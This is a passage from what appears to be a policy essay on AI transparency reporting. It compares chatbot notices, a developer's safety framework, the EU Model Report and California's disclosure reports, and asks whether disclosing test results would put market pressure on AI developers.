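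A "no" in the second column is not always a criticism. A chatbot notice is very informative to a man who thinks he has been talking to a woman in another city, even though it contains no information about weapons. The notice becomes a problem only if somebody counts it as frontier transparency.

A safety framework can't show whether Heron is dangerous either, but the promises in it still have value if a court can tell when Larkfield has broken them. Phrases such as "as appropriate" remove most of that value.

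Of the templates discussed here, the EU Model Report is the best designed to reveal risk, but the public sees at most a summary of it. California's reports reach far more people but contain much less information. A state could narrow that gap by requiring developers to publish test results in a fixed format and give the dangerous details only to officials.

Even a perfect disclosure form might not create the market pressure on AI developers that pollution reporting created on polluters. Investors sold shares in companies that reported large pollution releases because those releases were bad news for the business. A high score on a hacking test may be good news for a developer, since it suggests a more capable model that customers will pay for. Unless insurers or business customers start to treat such scores as a liability, regulators will have to supply much of that pressure.
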